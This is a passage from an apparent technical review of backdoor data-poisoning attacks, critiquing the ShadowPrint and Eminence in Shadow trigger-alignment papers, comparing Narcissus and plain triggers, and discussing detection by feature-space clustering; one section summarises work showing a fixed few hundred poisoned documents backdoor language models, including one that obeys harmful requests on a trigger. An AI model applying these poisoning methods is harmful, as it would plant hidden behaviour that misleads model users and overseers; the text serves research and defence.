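The paper is also unclear about which vectors the $Z_i$ are. It describes them as feature embeddings "in the last fully connected (FC) layer". In a standard classifier, that layer computes $W h(x) + b$, where the input $h(x)$ is the embedding and the output is the class scores, so the phrase could refer to either.

Aligning embeddings rather than scores matters because very different embeddings can produce the same scores. Suppose there are two classes and the rows of $W$ are $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$. The untriggered frog at $(1,0)$ and ship at $(0,1)$ then both get the scores $(1,-1)$. The cosine similarity is 1 between their scores but 0 between their embeddings, so an optimiser that used only scores would have nothing left to align. On CIFAR-10 the scores are just ten numbers, so an attacker who aligned them would be using a small summary of the surrogate's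 internal representation.

*The Eminence in Shadow* comes from the same group as ShadowPrint and develops the same idea. It specifies a "penultimate-layer feature extractor", meaning the layer before the class scores, so ShadowPrint probably aligned embeddings too. The two-term objective is evidence against this, because it measures distances between outputs of the full network $f$.

Under either reading, perfect alignment would make the surrogate assign most or all triggered images to one class. It would assign all of them to that class if their score vectors pointed in the same direction, and most of them if their embeddings did, with exceptions due only to the constants $b$. So a trigger that clusters very well would already behave like a universal adversarial perturbation on the surrogate, although the attacker would not have chosen the class, which would depend on the optimisation. The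 ShadowPrint experiments do not include the zero-poison control, which would test whether such a trigger also misleads an unpoisoned victim.

### Three attackers

Feng and colleagues test the attack with three levels of attacker knowledge. The white-box attacker knows the victim network's architecture and has part of its training data. The black-box attacker has part of the data but doesn't know the architecture. The data-free attacker has neither, and has to train a surrogate model on images from other sources.

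The term "black-box" understates the attacker's access here, because the attacker holds part of the victim's training set. Chen and colleagues used the same term for an attacker who had no training images except the poisoned ones. In the data-free scenario, the attacker still places poisoned samples in the victim's training set, so "data-free" describes only how the attacker computes the trigger.

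All three attackers may poison at most 0.05% of the training images, and none controls training. The data-free attack uses false labels. For the other two, Feng and colleagues test both dirty-label and clean-label poisoning.

The victims are ResNet18, ResNet34 and VGG13BN, which are convolutional networks that process images by sliding small filters across them. The same three networks serve as surrogates, so the experiments can pair each victim with its own architecture or a different one. ResNet18 and ResNet34 are 18-layer and 34-layer versions of one design, so pairing either with the 13-layer VGG13BN is a better test of whether a trigger transfers. *The Eminence in Shadow* later used a ResNet34 surrogate to attack transformers, a different kind of network, and its own trigger succeeded between 87% and nearly 100% of the time.

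### Success with five poisoned images

With ResNet34 as the surrogate, five mislabelled images in CIFAR-10 gave an attack success rate of 99.9% against a ResNet18 victim and 99.7% against another ResNet34. On CIFAR-100, five poisoned images gave 99.5% and 99.3%, respectively. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the unpoisoned model's in all four cases.

The clean-label results are more surprising. Poisoning five correctly labelled images, 0.1% of the target class in CIFAR-10, gave attack success rates of 96.2% against ResNet18, 99.9% against ResNet34 and 100% against VGG13BN, again with a ResNet34 surrogate. With 25 images, all three rates rounded to 100%. Turner and colleagues' plain patch had mostly failed on correctly labelled images because the network could learn to classify them without using the patch.

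Alignment suggests a way around that obstacle. If the trigger moves a picture of a bird away from other birds and towards the cluster of triggered images, the usual signs of a bird become less useful, and the network has to rely more on the trigger to fit the label. Turner and colleagues got a similar effect by distorting the images before adding the trigger. ShadowPrint's trigger might make the usual signs less useful while also serving as the signal the network learns, though Feng and colleagues don't test this explanation.

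The ShadowPrint paper's description of its experiments also omits the training settings, such as whether the victim flipped and cropped the images. Those steps greatly affected how well Turner and colleagues' patch worked. A pattern that covers the whole image should be less sensitive to cropping than a patch in one corner.

### The data-free results

For the data-free attack, Feng and colleagues computed the trigger with a ResNet34 surrogate and CIFAR-100 images, then attacked models trained on the two other datasets.

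| Victim | Dataset | Clean accuracy without poisoning | Clean accuracy after the attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | CIFAR-10 | 92.0% | 90.8% | 91.3% |
| VGG13BN | CIFAR-10 | 91.9% | 90.3% | 85.9% |
| ResNet18 | TinyImageNet | 50.8% | 45.8% | 100% |
| VGG13BN | TinyImageNet | 49.3% | 46.5% | 100% |

The CIFAR-10 test is weak evidence that the attack works without knowledge of the data. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have different classes and no images in common, but the same researchers assembled both from one large collection of small photographs, and the images are the same size and look alike. A surrogate trained on one will therefore learn features useful for the other. Showing that the attack needs no knowledge of the data would require a surrogate trained on much less related images, such as satellite pictures or medical scans.

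But the attack did worse on CIFAR-10 than on TinyImageNet, the opposite of what we would expect if similarity between the datasets were the main reason for success. Part of the reason may be that, at the same poison rate, the poisoned images make up a larger share of the target class in TinyImageNet. Or perhaps the trigger disrupts TinyImageNet models so strongly that poisoning contributes little. The results don't distinguish between these explanations.

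### How strong the trigger has to be

The attack's success depends sharply on the trigger weight. On CIFAR-10, Feng and colleagues tested nine combinations of victim and surrogate models at several weights. Success rates ranged from 20.0% to 56.8% at a weight of 0.1, and all nine were above 99% at 0.2. Clean accuracy hardly changed.

The ShadowPrint paper concludes that an attacker can finely balance success against stealth, but the figures look more like a threshold. Somewhere between the two weights, the attack goes from failing on most images to working on practically all of them. The 20% success rate near the bottom of the range isn't far from the 10% or so that a ten-class model can score with no backdoor.

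At a weight of 0.2, each pixel takes a fifth of its value from the pattern. If the pattern stays within the normal range of brightness, a pixel can change by up to a fifth of that range, which isn't tiny. Feng and colleagues describe the visible differences as subtle, and they may be in a small photograph. Chen and colleagues used the same weight for their poisoned photographs in 2017, so alignment has not made the trigger fainter than an ordinary blend.

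The results at the lower weight say more about transfer than those at 0.2, where everything works. If ShadowPrint exploited details of a particular network, the surrogate with the victim's own architecture should give the best trigger. At a weight of 0.1 it often didn't:

| Victim | ResNet18 surrogate | ResNet34 surrogate | VGG13BN surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 39.5% | 41.5% | 29.4% |
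| ResNet34 | 46.4% | 50.0% | 42.7% |
| VGG13BN | 20.0% | 56.8% | 21.1% |

The ResNet34 surrogate produced the most successful trigger against all three victims. Against VGG13BN, it beat the trigger built using VGG13BN itself as the surrogate by more than 35 points. There is only one figure per combination, so this could be partly luck, but there is no sign that knowing the victim's architecture helps. Keeping the architecture secret may therefore give a defender little protection. The results also leave open whether surrogate embeddings matter in the way the theory requires, since a pattern that disturbs image classifiers in general would transfer just as well.

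### How much data the attacker needs

Feng and colleagues criticise earlier attacks for relying too heavily on access to training data, and they tested how much ShadowPrint needs. When the attacker computed the trigger from 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, the success rate ranged from 93.3% to 99.8% across the nine combinations. With 20%, it was at least 99.7% in all of them.

The attack still works when the attacker has only 10% of CIFAR-10, but that is 5,000 images, the size of one full class. Feng and colleagues note that Narcissus needs training data only from its target class, so ShadowPrint's attacker had at least as many training images in this experiment as a Narcissus attacker with the whole target class. ShadowPrint's images don't all have to come from one class, which may make them easier to collect. The attacker alters a small number of images and computes the trigger from a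 much larger collection, which he only needs to read.

The data-free scenario is therefore more important than its four results suggest. An attacker who can compute the trigger from public images doesn't need the 5,000 private ones, although on CIFAR-10 the success rate dropped to between 86% and 91%.

### Lost accuracy on TinyImageNet

Feng and colleagues say that clean accuracy falls by no more than one point in most cases. TinyImageNet is the exception, and the pattern there is strange. The table gives clean accuracy with ResNet34 as the surrogate. The attack succeeded at least 99.8% of the time in all of these cases.

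| Victim | Unpoisoned | 10 dirty-label | 50 dirty-label | 10 clean-label | 50 clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 50.8% | 45.4% | 45.8% | 45.9% | 46.3% |
| ResNet34 | 52.5% | 48.1% | 45.6% | 47.7% | 46.9% |
| VGG13BN | 49.3% | 46.7% | 46.2% | 46.1% | 46.1% |

The drops in accuracy range from 2.6 to 6.9 points and average between four and five. Ten images in 100,000 are very unlikely to cause drops that large. TinyImageNet has 200 classes, so each makes up half a percent of a balanced test set, and misclassifying every image in the target class would lower accuracy by at most half a point. To lose five points, the model would have to start misclassifying many ordinary images from many other classes.

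The poisoned images probably did not cause the loss in accuracy, because poisoning five times as many barely increased it. The average drop rose from 4.1 to 5.0 points with false labels, and from 4.3 to 4.4 with correct ones. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, because accuracy fell in all twelve cases, and random differences between training runs would have raised it in some.

The most likely explanation is that the group trained the unpoisoned models slightly differently from the poisoned ones, perhaps for longer or on images prepared differently. The drop appears again in *The Eminence in Shadow*, where convolutional networks lose between 2.2 and 7.6 points on TinyImageNet with ten poisoned images, but transformers lose at most 1.5. A mismatch in the convolutional networks' training would fit that pattern, although neither paper explains the drop.

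This means that the accuracy figures for TinyImageNet can't be used to measure how much the attack lowers accuracy, and the drop might be close to zero. It also affects the zero-poison control, because a fair control needs an unpoisoned model trained in exactly the same way as the poisoned ones, and the published baseline may not have been. It doesn't show that the success rates are wrong.

### Rival attacks and repeated runs

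Feng and colleagues call ShadowPrint's success rates superior, but their tables include no other attacks. Readers have to compare the rates with results from papers that used different networks, datasets and training methods. *The Eminence in Shadow* includes nine older attacks in its tables alongside Eminence, but ShadowPrint isn't one of them.

ShadowPrint stands out for how little of the target class it poisons, but its overall poison rate wasn't a breakthrough. Chen and colleagues had already reported more than 90% success from around 50 poisoned images, or 0.008% of their training set, without using a surrogate model. Those 50 made up roughly a tenth of the images with the target label, whereas five poisoned images are a much smaller share of a CIFAR-10 class.

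An attacker can also use fewer poisoned images by choosing them well, without changing the trigger. *Diversity Matters* (2026) describes a method that groups candidate images by their features in a pretrained network, with one group for each image the attacker can poison, and picks the most central image in each group. With ordinary BadNets and Blended triggers, its success rate averaged 96.30% across three datasets at what the paper describes as very low poisoning rates, 4.60 points above the next best selection method. Like ShadowPrint, the method uses clustering in feature space, but it does so to find images that differ from one another. ShadowPrint's attacker tries to make images alike once they carry the trigger, so an attacker could combine the two.

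If the choice of images makes that much difference, a result based on five of them may depend heavily on which five the attacker picked. Feng and colleagues give a single success rate for each setting, without an average over repeated runs or a measure of spread, even though they claim stability as one of the attack's advantages. Their high rates recur across many combinations of victim and surrogate, so a lucky draw is unlikely to explain them all. Smaller differences, such as the gap between 96.2% and 99.9% for two clean-label victims, are harder to interpret. A comparison with the older attacks would need several random draws of five images and a Blended trigger given the same five places in the training set.

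## Why a handful of poisoned images can be enough

At a poison rate of 0.01%, a network trains on about 10,000 clean images for every poisoned one. The clean images mostly don't counteract the poisoned ones, because they don't contain the trigger and so teach the network little about it. For the same reason, adding more clean images does little to protect the victim.

### Rate or count?

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, directly tested whether more clean data dilutes the poison in language models. They trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. Every model learned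 to produce gibberish after the trigger when its training data included 250 of these documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and this made little difference to how well the poisons worked. This matters because larger models learn more from each example, which might have offset the extra clean text in the comparison across sizes. When they fine-tuned a finished chat model to obey harmful requests that came with a trigger, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how well a given number of poisons worked.

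In one set of experiments, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. When many poisoned examples shared a training batch, the model needed more of them to learn the backdoor, perhaps because it has to make a certain number of successive updates on poisoned data. This may help explain the image results, since image classifiers usually go through their training data many times. Over 200 passes, five poisoned images take part in about 1,000 updates.

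### One poisoned sample in a linear model

A simple model shows why the size of the clean dataset can drop out. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025), in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, consider a linear classifier with a weight vector $f$, which assigns an input $x$ to the target class if $f \cdot x \geq 0$. Training minimises

$$\tfrac12\lVert f\rVert^2 + C\sum_{(x,y)} \max(0,\,1 - y\,f\cdot x)$$

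where $y$ is 1 for the target class and −1 for the other class, and $C$ sets how heavily errors count. The attacker adds a single poisoned input $ru$ with the label 1. Here $u$ is a direction of length 1 and $r$ is the strength of the poison.

Suppose first that clean inputs are always zero in the direction $u$, as with a pixel that is black in every picture. Clean inputs then have no effect on $a$, the component of $f$ along $u$. Training minimises $\tfrac12 a^2 + C\max(0, 1-ar)$ over $a$. As long as the poison's score $ar$ is below 1, this pushes $a$ towards $Cr$, which would make the score $Cr^2$. The classifier therefore learns the poison fully if $r > 1/\sqrt{C}$. This condition doesn't depend on the number of clean inputs, $n$, so one poison works as well among a billion clean inputs as among a thousand.

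Real data are rarely so obliging. Let $R$ be the length of the longest clean input, and let $\tau$ be the largest cosine, ignoring sign, between a clean input and $u$. If all the clean inputs push against the poison as hard as they can, the condition becomes

$$r\,(r - n\tau R) > \frac{1}{C}$$

One poisoned input is still enough, but its strength must now grow in proportion to the size of the dataset. For a linear classifier with as many training images and pixels as CIFAR-10, a random direction gives a $\tau$ of about 0.09. The guarantee then requires a poisoned input more than 4,000 times as long as the longest clean one.

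In practice, clean inputs don't all push in the same direction, and much weaker poisons work. Peinemann and colleagues extended their proof to a class of neural networks and trained one to tell vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10. A single poison, no longer than the longest clean image, made the network give every triggered test image the attacker's label. However, the trigger they added at test time was about four times as long as any clean image, far stronger than a faint blend. A trigger that strong dominates the image, so the network responds to every triggered image much as it responded to the poison.

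The attacker in ShadowPrint aims for a similar result with a weaker pattern. The number of poisoned images an attack needs therefore depends on how similarly the network responds to them and to new images with the trigger.

### Plain triggers with few poisons

The number of poisoned images needed varies with the trigger. The best evidence comes from *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022), which compares its own attack with several older ones at very low poison rates. The table gives attack success rates averaged over three random selections of images. PubFig is a set of 12,454 photographs of 83 public figures.

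| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 poisons | PubFig, 3 poisons | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | False | 88.12% | 0.00% | 0.39% |
| Blended | False | 77.99% | 30.17% | 0.47% |
| BadNets patch | Correct | 2.60% | 0.00% | 0.23% |
| Blended | Correct | 1.40% | 1.55% | 0.52% |
| Turner and colleagues' distorted images | Correct | 3.21% | 0.15% | 1.72% |
| Narcissus | Correct | 97.36% | 99.89% | 85.81% |

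With false labels, plain triggers do surprisingly well on CIFAR-10. A BadNets patch reached 88% success here with 25 images, so ShadowPrint's lead over plain triggers on this dataset is much smaller than the figures in *The Eminence in Shadow* suggest. That paper reports that BadNets and Blended need a poison rate of 7%, or 3,500 images, to exceed 90% success.

On Tiny-ImageNet, the same plain triggers failed completely with twice as many poisoned images. Those images also made up a much larger share of the target class, so none of the number of poisoned images, the poisoning rate or the class share explains the difference. The reason could be that Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes and is harder to learn, or that Zeng and colleagues rotated its training images at random, which they did not do for CIFAR-10.

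ShadowPrint reached nearly 100% with the same number of poisons on Tiny-ImageNet. The victim models were trained differently, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain a 99-point gap. An optimised trigger seems to matter most where plain triggers fail.

### Narcissus and the target class

Zeng and colleagues designed Narcissus for an attacker who can see images from the target class but not from any other class, such as someone who supplies photographs of their own face to a face-recognition system. The attacker uses a surrogate model $f_s$ to find a faint pattern $\delta$ that makes images from the target class $t$ look even more typical of it:

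$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\delta}\sum_{x\in D_t}\mathcal{L}\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

Here $D_t$ is the set of target-class images, and a limit on $\delta$ keeps the change to each pixel small. The attacker adds the pattern to a few target-class images without changing their labels and uses a stronger version of it at test time.

The Narcissus paper argues that older clean-label attacks need many poisons because their triggers have nothing to do with the target class, so the victim's network has to learn the association from scratch. But the Narcissus pattern already resembles a feature of the class. The paper also suggests that three images were enough on PubFig because faces vary less than the objects in the other two datasets, which makes it easier to find a pattern that strongly indicates one class without conflicting with the others.

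The attack can work even if the surrogate isn't trained on the target class. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet pictures and then briefly on the target class. When they left out the second step, the attack still succeeded 85.88% of the time. This makes it less likely that the trigger works only by capturing what is typical of the target class. It may work partly because image classifiers in general respond strongly to its pattern.

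ShadowPrint's attacker needs only a few poisoned images despite computing the trigger without using the target class, so resemblance to that class can't be necessary. Eminence instead explains the small number by where the triggered images end up in feature space.

### Eminence's explanation

The explanation in *The Eminence in Shadow* begins with the space between classes. Take two classes with average embeddings $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which the paper calls prototypes. The "ambiguous boundary band" between them is the set of embeddings $z$ with

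$$\left|\left\langle z - \frac{\mu_1+\mu_2}{2},\; \mu_1-\mu_2\right\rangle\right| \leq \varepsilon$$

According to the paper, few clean images are almost equally far from both prototypes, so a handful of relabelled samples can move the boundary without causing many errors on clean images.

The next step is to put the triggered images into such a band. The attacker computes the trigger by minimising an aggregation loss, which is the average distance between the embeddings of triggered images on a surrogate:

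$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{agg}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_i\neq x_j}\,\lVert h_s(T(x_i)) - h_s(T(x_j))\rVert_2$$

This is close to ShadowPrint's loss, but it uses distance instead of cosine similarity. Each batch contains images from many classes, and the paper argues that this keeps the triggered images from settling near any one prototype. They should gather in a region where all the classes meet, which Proposition 2 is meant to show.

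By Proposition 1, once the triggered images are in the band, $k$ poisoned samples with the target label move the boundary across them. The share of points in the band that the network still doesn't assign to the target class falls as $e^{-ck}$ for some constant $c$, while clean accuracy falls only in proportion to $k/N$, where $N$ is the training set size.

Each step of this explanation has problems. If it were right, five poisoned images would be enough because the triggered images already lie on the border and need only a small shift.

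### Does the band do what the argument needs?

The band includes points far from both classes. Suppose the prototypes are $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$. The condition becomes $|2z_1| \leq \varepsilon$, where $z_1$ is the first coordinate of $z$, so the band is a thin, infinitely long vertical strip. It contains the point $(0,100)$, which is far from both classes. A cluster of triggered images could therefore satisfy the definition and still lie far outside the clean data. In that case, the cluster's distance from the clean data, rather than its ambiguity, would explain why a network can learn a new label for it with little effect on clean images.

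*The Eminence in Shadow* also claims that a relabelled sample in the band shifts the model's parameters about ten times as much as one from the interior of a class. The paper's evaluation doesn't include the measurement behind this claim, and the usual loss doesn't produce such an advantage in the last layer. There, the update to the target class's weights is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability for that class. For a typical frog relabelled "bird", $p$ is close to 0, so the update is nearly full size. For an image halfway between frog and bird, $p$ is about a half, so the update is about half that size. The advantage of the band would instead be that a smaller update is enough to change the prediction.

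The exception is an image from the interior of the target class, where $p$ is close to 1 and the update is almost zero. Ordinary clean-label poisons are in this region, and moving them to the border would make them far more effective.

### Testing Proposition 1

The proof follows a single point $z$ in the band. The target class starts at most $\varepsilon$ behind its rival there. Each poison changes the gap by some amount, which is $m$ on average and never larger than $B$ in size. The proof treats these amounts as independent and adds them up. It then applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent bounded quantities is likely to stray from its average. The result is

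$$\Pr[\text{failure}] \leq e^{-ck}, \qquad c = \frac{m^2}{8B^2}$$

provided that $km/2 > \varepsilon$.

An average can't exceed the maximum, so $m \leq B$ and $c$ is at most $1/8$. This puts a ceiling on what the proposition can promise:

| Poison count | Highest success rate that the bound can guarantee |
|---|---|
| 5 | 46% |
| 10 | 71% |
| 24 | 95% |
| 37 | 99% |

Even these figures require every poison to have the maximum effect. If the average effect is half the maximum, guaranteeing 95% takes 96 poisons. The measured success rates, mostly above 99% with five poisons on CIFAR-10, are consistent with a guarantee of at least 46%, but the bound doesn't explain why they are so high. The introduction to *The Eminence in Shadow* mentions controlled experiments in which five to ten poisons push the probability above 95%, in line with the predicted exponential, but the evaluation reports no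 such experiment.

The proviso $km/2 > \varepsilon$ raises a further difficulty because it makes the poison rate matter again. The proof estimates the effect of each poison with influence functions, a standard approximation of how much a trained model would change if one training example were added. In that approximation, the effect of one example is proportional to $1/N$, so $m$ and $B$ both shrink as the dataset grows. Their ratio stays the same, and so does $c$, but $km/2$ shrinks if $k$ is fixed. For a band of fixed width, $k$ therefore has to grow in proportion to $N$ to satisfy the proviso. Read literally, the theory predicts that the attacker needs a minimum *rate*, which is the opposite of what Souly and colleagues found in language models.

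Two of the proof's assumptions don't fit neural networks well. One is that the training loss is strongly convex around the clean model, meaning it curves upwards in every direction by at least some fixed amount. In the networks used here, multiplying the weights of one layer by a constant and dividing those of the next by the same constant typically leaves every prediction unchanged. The loss is therefore flat along that direction, unless the training also penalises large weights. The paper describes this as a strong assumption, made to keep the analysis tractable.

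The other assumption is that the poisons contribute independently and that their contributions add up. In real training, once a network has learned to label the first triggered image "bird", a second one with almost the same embedding changes the network little. Eminence's trigger is designed to make the embeddings alike, so this assumption becomes less accurate as the trigger works better. If all the embeddings were identical, five poisons would be much the same as one poison that the network sees five times as often. That would explain why so few poisons are needed more directly than an exponential law does.

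### Testing Proposition 2

Proposition 2 has three premises: the prototypes of different classes point in different directions, the triggered embeddings lie within a distance $r$ of their centre, and this centre is "balanced", meaning it lies within a distance $\kappa$ of the midplane between every pair of prototypes. It follows that every triggered embedding lies within $\kappa + r$ of every midplane.

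The proof applies the triangle inequality once. If the centre is close to the midplanes and the points are close to the centre, the points are close to the midplanes. The proof doesn't use the first premise. It relies almost entirely on the balance premise, which is nearly the same as the conclusion, since both mean that the triggered images lie between the classes.

So the question is whether minimising the aggregation loss produces balance. The argument in *The Eminence in Shadow* is that any bias towards one prototype would increase the loss for images from other classes. But the loss depends only on the differences between triggered embeddings, and adding the same vector $v$ to all of them changes nothing:

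$$(z_i + v) - (z_j + v) = z_i - z_j$$

A tight cluster in the middle of the ship class therefore has the same loss as an equally tight cluster on the border of all ten classes. If every triggered image landed exactly on the ship prototype, the loss would be zero, its minimum. The optimisation might still tend to settle between the classes because of how networks arrange their features, but someone would have to measure that. The paper states that its experiments logged the radius $r$, but it gives no values for $\kappa$.

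Before introducing the aggregation loss, the paper describes a conflicting objective, in which the attacker pulls triggered embeddings towards the prototype of the target class, roughly as FFCBA does. The algorithm uses only the aggregation loss, which has no target.

### How well Eminence works

The experiments are more persuasive than the theory. *The Eminence in Shadow* tests attackers with three levels of knowledge at a poison rate of 0.01%. The white-box attacker has the victim's architecture and similar data, the gray-box attacker has only similar data, and the black-box attacker has neither. Across three datasets and three convolutional networks, with both false and correct labels, the success rates range from 94.3% to 100%. Only four of the 54 rates are below 99%, all for attacks with correct labels (clean-label attacks).

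Eminence's gray-box clean-label results probably don't all count as new evidence. Feng and colleagues published clean-label results for ShadowPrint at the same poison rate, also with a ResNet34 surrogate. For at least seven of the nine combinations of victim model and dataset, both the success rate and the change in clean accuracy match to a tenth of a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, for example, ResNet18 gains 0.9 points of accuracy and has a success rate of 99.8% in both papers. Separate training runs are unlikely to agree so closely, so the two papers probably report the same runs. If so, the matching figures don't show that Eminence's loss gives the same results as ShadowPrint's.

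In all 18 comparisons on transformers, the attack did better when the attacker optimised the trigger on the victim's own architecture than on a ResNet34. The gap ranged from 0.2 to 9.6 points and averaged 4.5. If any strange pattern over the whole image worked equally well, the choice of surrogate wouldn't matter. The attacker's success rate also rose with the amount of data, from around 90% with 5% of the training data to above 99% with 15% to 20%. Both findings suggest that the optimisation contributes something, but the success rate was still around 90% with a mismatched surrogate, so a strange pattern alone could explain much of the attack's success.

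The comparison with older attacks is harder to interpret because the triggers probably differed in strength. On CIFAR-10, Eminence had a success rate of 99.0%, and the next best attack, Narcissus, had 39.1%. Eminence comes close to 100% as its blending weight approaches 0.2, at which a pixel can change by about 51 of its 255 brightness levels. Zeng and colleagues limited Narcissus to 16 levels in the training images and 48 at test time. ShadowPrint and Eminence both succeed much less often at lower weights, so a fair comparison would set the same limit on pixel changes for every attack.

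### The rival explanation

A simpler explanation needs neither the band nor the exponential law. Suppose the trigger is already a universal adversarial perturbation, so that an unpoisoned victim model would put nearly every triggered image into one class, say "ship". If the attacker wants "bird" instead, five poisoned images labelled "bird" would only have to change the label of a group that the network already forms in response to the trigger.

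In both this account and Eminence's, the trigger brings the images together before any poisoning. Eminence's explanation puts them on the border between classes, while this one puts them inside a single class. Nothing in the aggregation loss favours the border, which is one reason to take this account seriously.

It also explains why correct labels hardly reduce the attack's success. If the trigger makes the network classify an image as a ship, a triggered bird labelled "bird" produces an error that training has to correct, just as a mislabelled frog would, even though the bird's label is correct. Eminence's account can support a similar argument, because an image on the border is also hard to classify.

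Some evidence suggests that attacks using universal adversarial perturbations still depend on poisoning. *The Eminence in Shadow* lists an older attack called TUAP, which uses such a perturbation as its trigger and needs a poison rate of 0.3%, or 150 images on CIFAR-10, to exceed 90% success. If universal perturbations made poisoning nearly unnecessary, TUAP should need far fewer images, unless its perturbation was much weaker. Yin and colleagues' noise patterns also succeeded on fewer than 30% of images when the victim was unpoisoned and had a different architecture from the surrogate.

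### The missing control

A zero-poison control, which tests the trigger on an unpoisoned model, would largely settle the matter, but neither paper reports one. The "baseline" column in Feng and colleagues' tables gives only the clean accuracy of unpoisoned models, and *The Eminence in Shadow* describes no test of the trigger on such a model. Peinemann and colleagues included such a control as a routine check, adding their trigger to test data and running a clean model on that data.

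Zeng and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.44% for an unpoisoned model on CIFAR-10, but their table doesn't identify the trigger. The model misclassified 4.41% of ordinary test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.49% of images from other classes would be classified as the target class without any trigger. A rate of 0.44% is about what we would expect if the images carried no trigger, or one that had no effect on a clean model. If they carried the Narcissus trigger, the low rate would be strong evidence that the attack needed poisoning to work.

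For ShadowPrint and Eminence, the usual version of the control would not be enough, because neither attacker uses the target class to compute the trigger. An unpoisoned model might classify every triggered image as "ship", and the success rate for the target class "bird" would still be zero. Averaged over all ten possible targets, the rate would be 10%, however powerful the trigger was. A low rate would show that the trigger needs some poisoning to work, but it would not rule out the rival explanation. The control has to show how the triggered images are distributed over all the classes, and preferably how close together their embeddings are.

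| Triggered images on an unpoisoned model | What this would favour |
|---|---|
| Most go to the attacker's target | The trigger works without a backdoor |
| Most go to one other class | The trigger forms the group, and the poisons name it |
| They scatter over many classes, but their embeddings are close together | Eminence's account, with the group on a border |
| They mostly keep their own classes, or scatter with embeddings far apart | The victim learns the trigger from the poisons, as in an ordinary backdoor |

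The last row would be the most surprising, because it would mean that grouping images on the surrogate does not carry over to the victim and that something else makes the trigger easy to learn.

Changing the target class would provide another test. If unpoisoned models tend to classify triggered images as ships, an attacker who chooses "ship" should need fewer poisoned images than one who chooses "bird". Under Eminence's account, the triggered images are about equally close to every class, so the choice should make little difference. The test would require training several unpoisoned models, since the favoured class might vary between training runs.

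Without these results, the better-supported claim is the one both accounts share, that a strong trigger gives different images similar embeddings and so leaves the model less to learn from the poisoned images. The transformer results and the success of the clean-label attacks both fit this claim. The further claim that the images gather in an ambiguous band has much less support.

### Which images the attacker poisons

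The number of poisoned images an attacker needs also depends on which images they alter. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied this for clean-label attacks with ordinary triggers. They reasoned that such an attacker could get part of the benefit of false labels by poisoning images of birds that don't look much like other birds.

They found such images without seeing any other class by using a publicly available pretrained network to measure how far each image's embedding lay from its nearest neighbours in the target class. The table gives success rates against a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 250 poisoned images, or 5% of the target class. SIG is an attack that uses a pattern of faint stripes as its trigger.

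| Trigger | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 30.81% | 90.01% |
| Blended | 28.94% | 47.68% |
| SIG | 50.28% | 81.65% |

With the BadNets patch, 250 hard images did better than 1,000 random ones, which gave 78.28%. So with the same trigger, choosing which images to poison can help more than poisoning four times as many. The Blended trigger gained much less from selection. Even 1,000 hard images gave only 67.81%, so selection can't make up for every weakness in a trigger.

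The method in *Diversity Matters* selects images from across feature space, whereas Nguyen and colleagues pick the outliers of one class. The two methods may work for different reasons. Outliers force the network to use the trigger, while from a varied selection it learns that the trigger predicts the label whatever else is in the picture.

Both benefits might be smaller with a trigger like ShadowPrint's. If the trigger already overrides the picture, every triggered image is hard to classify by its ordinary features, and any five of them have nearly the same embedding. Comparing an attack that poisons five easy images with one that poisons five hard ones, using the same aligned trigger, would test this. If the attack worked much better with the hard images, the network would still be relying on the picture beneath the trigger, and the alignment would be less complete than either explanation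 assumes.

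## Whether poisoned data stand apart in feature space

If an aligned trigger gives different images nearly the same embedding, the poisoned samples should form a small, dense group among the training images of the target class. A defender who has the training data could look for that group and delete it. The defender would have to compute the embeddings with the victim's trained network, because they have no access to the attacker's surrogate.

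Qi and colleagues call the assumption behind such filters latent separability. The assumption is that in a network trained on poisoned data, the poisoned and clean samples of the target class form separate clusters in feature space, while the samples of every other class form only one. The second part matters because the defender usually doesn't know which class is the target and has to identify it by the split.

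Qi and colleagues give two rough explanations for the split. One is that the trigger produces a dominant signal. To label a picture of a frog "bird", the network has to override every frog feature in the picture, so it learns a response to the trigger that outweighs all other features. Only the poisoned images contain the trigger, so only their embeddings have this large component. The other is that the network learns a separate shortcut, recognising birds by their features and poisoned images by the trigger alone. Because these two tasks have little in common, nothing in training pushes the network to represent the two kinds of image alike.

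Neural collapse, the tendency of embeddings with the same label to draw together during training, makes poisoned frogs harder to separate from clean birds, because both are labeled "bird". If the collapse were complete, a poisoned frog and a clean bird would have the same embedding, and no filter could tell them apart by their embeddings. In real networks the collapse is incomplete. *Thinking Wrong in Silence* (Parekh, 2026), a study of backdoors in language models, cites work by Xihe Gu and others, who found that backdoors make the collapse less complete. Whether a filter succeeds therefore depends on how far apart the two groups are compared with the spread within each.

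### Activation clustering and spectral signatures

Bryant Chen and others proposed activation clustering in 2018. As Tan and Shokri describe it, the defender trains a network on the suspect data and then does the following for each class:

1. Record the embedding of every image that the network assigns to the class.
2. Compress each embedding to between 10 and 15 numbers.
3. Split the compressed embeddings into two clusters with k-means, an algorithm that places two centres so that the points lie as close as possible to the nearer one.
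4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

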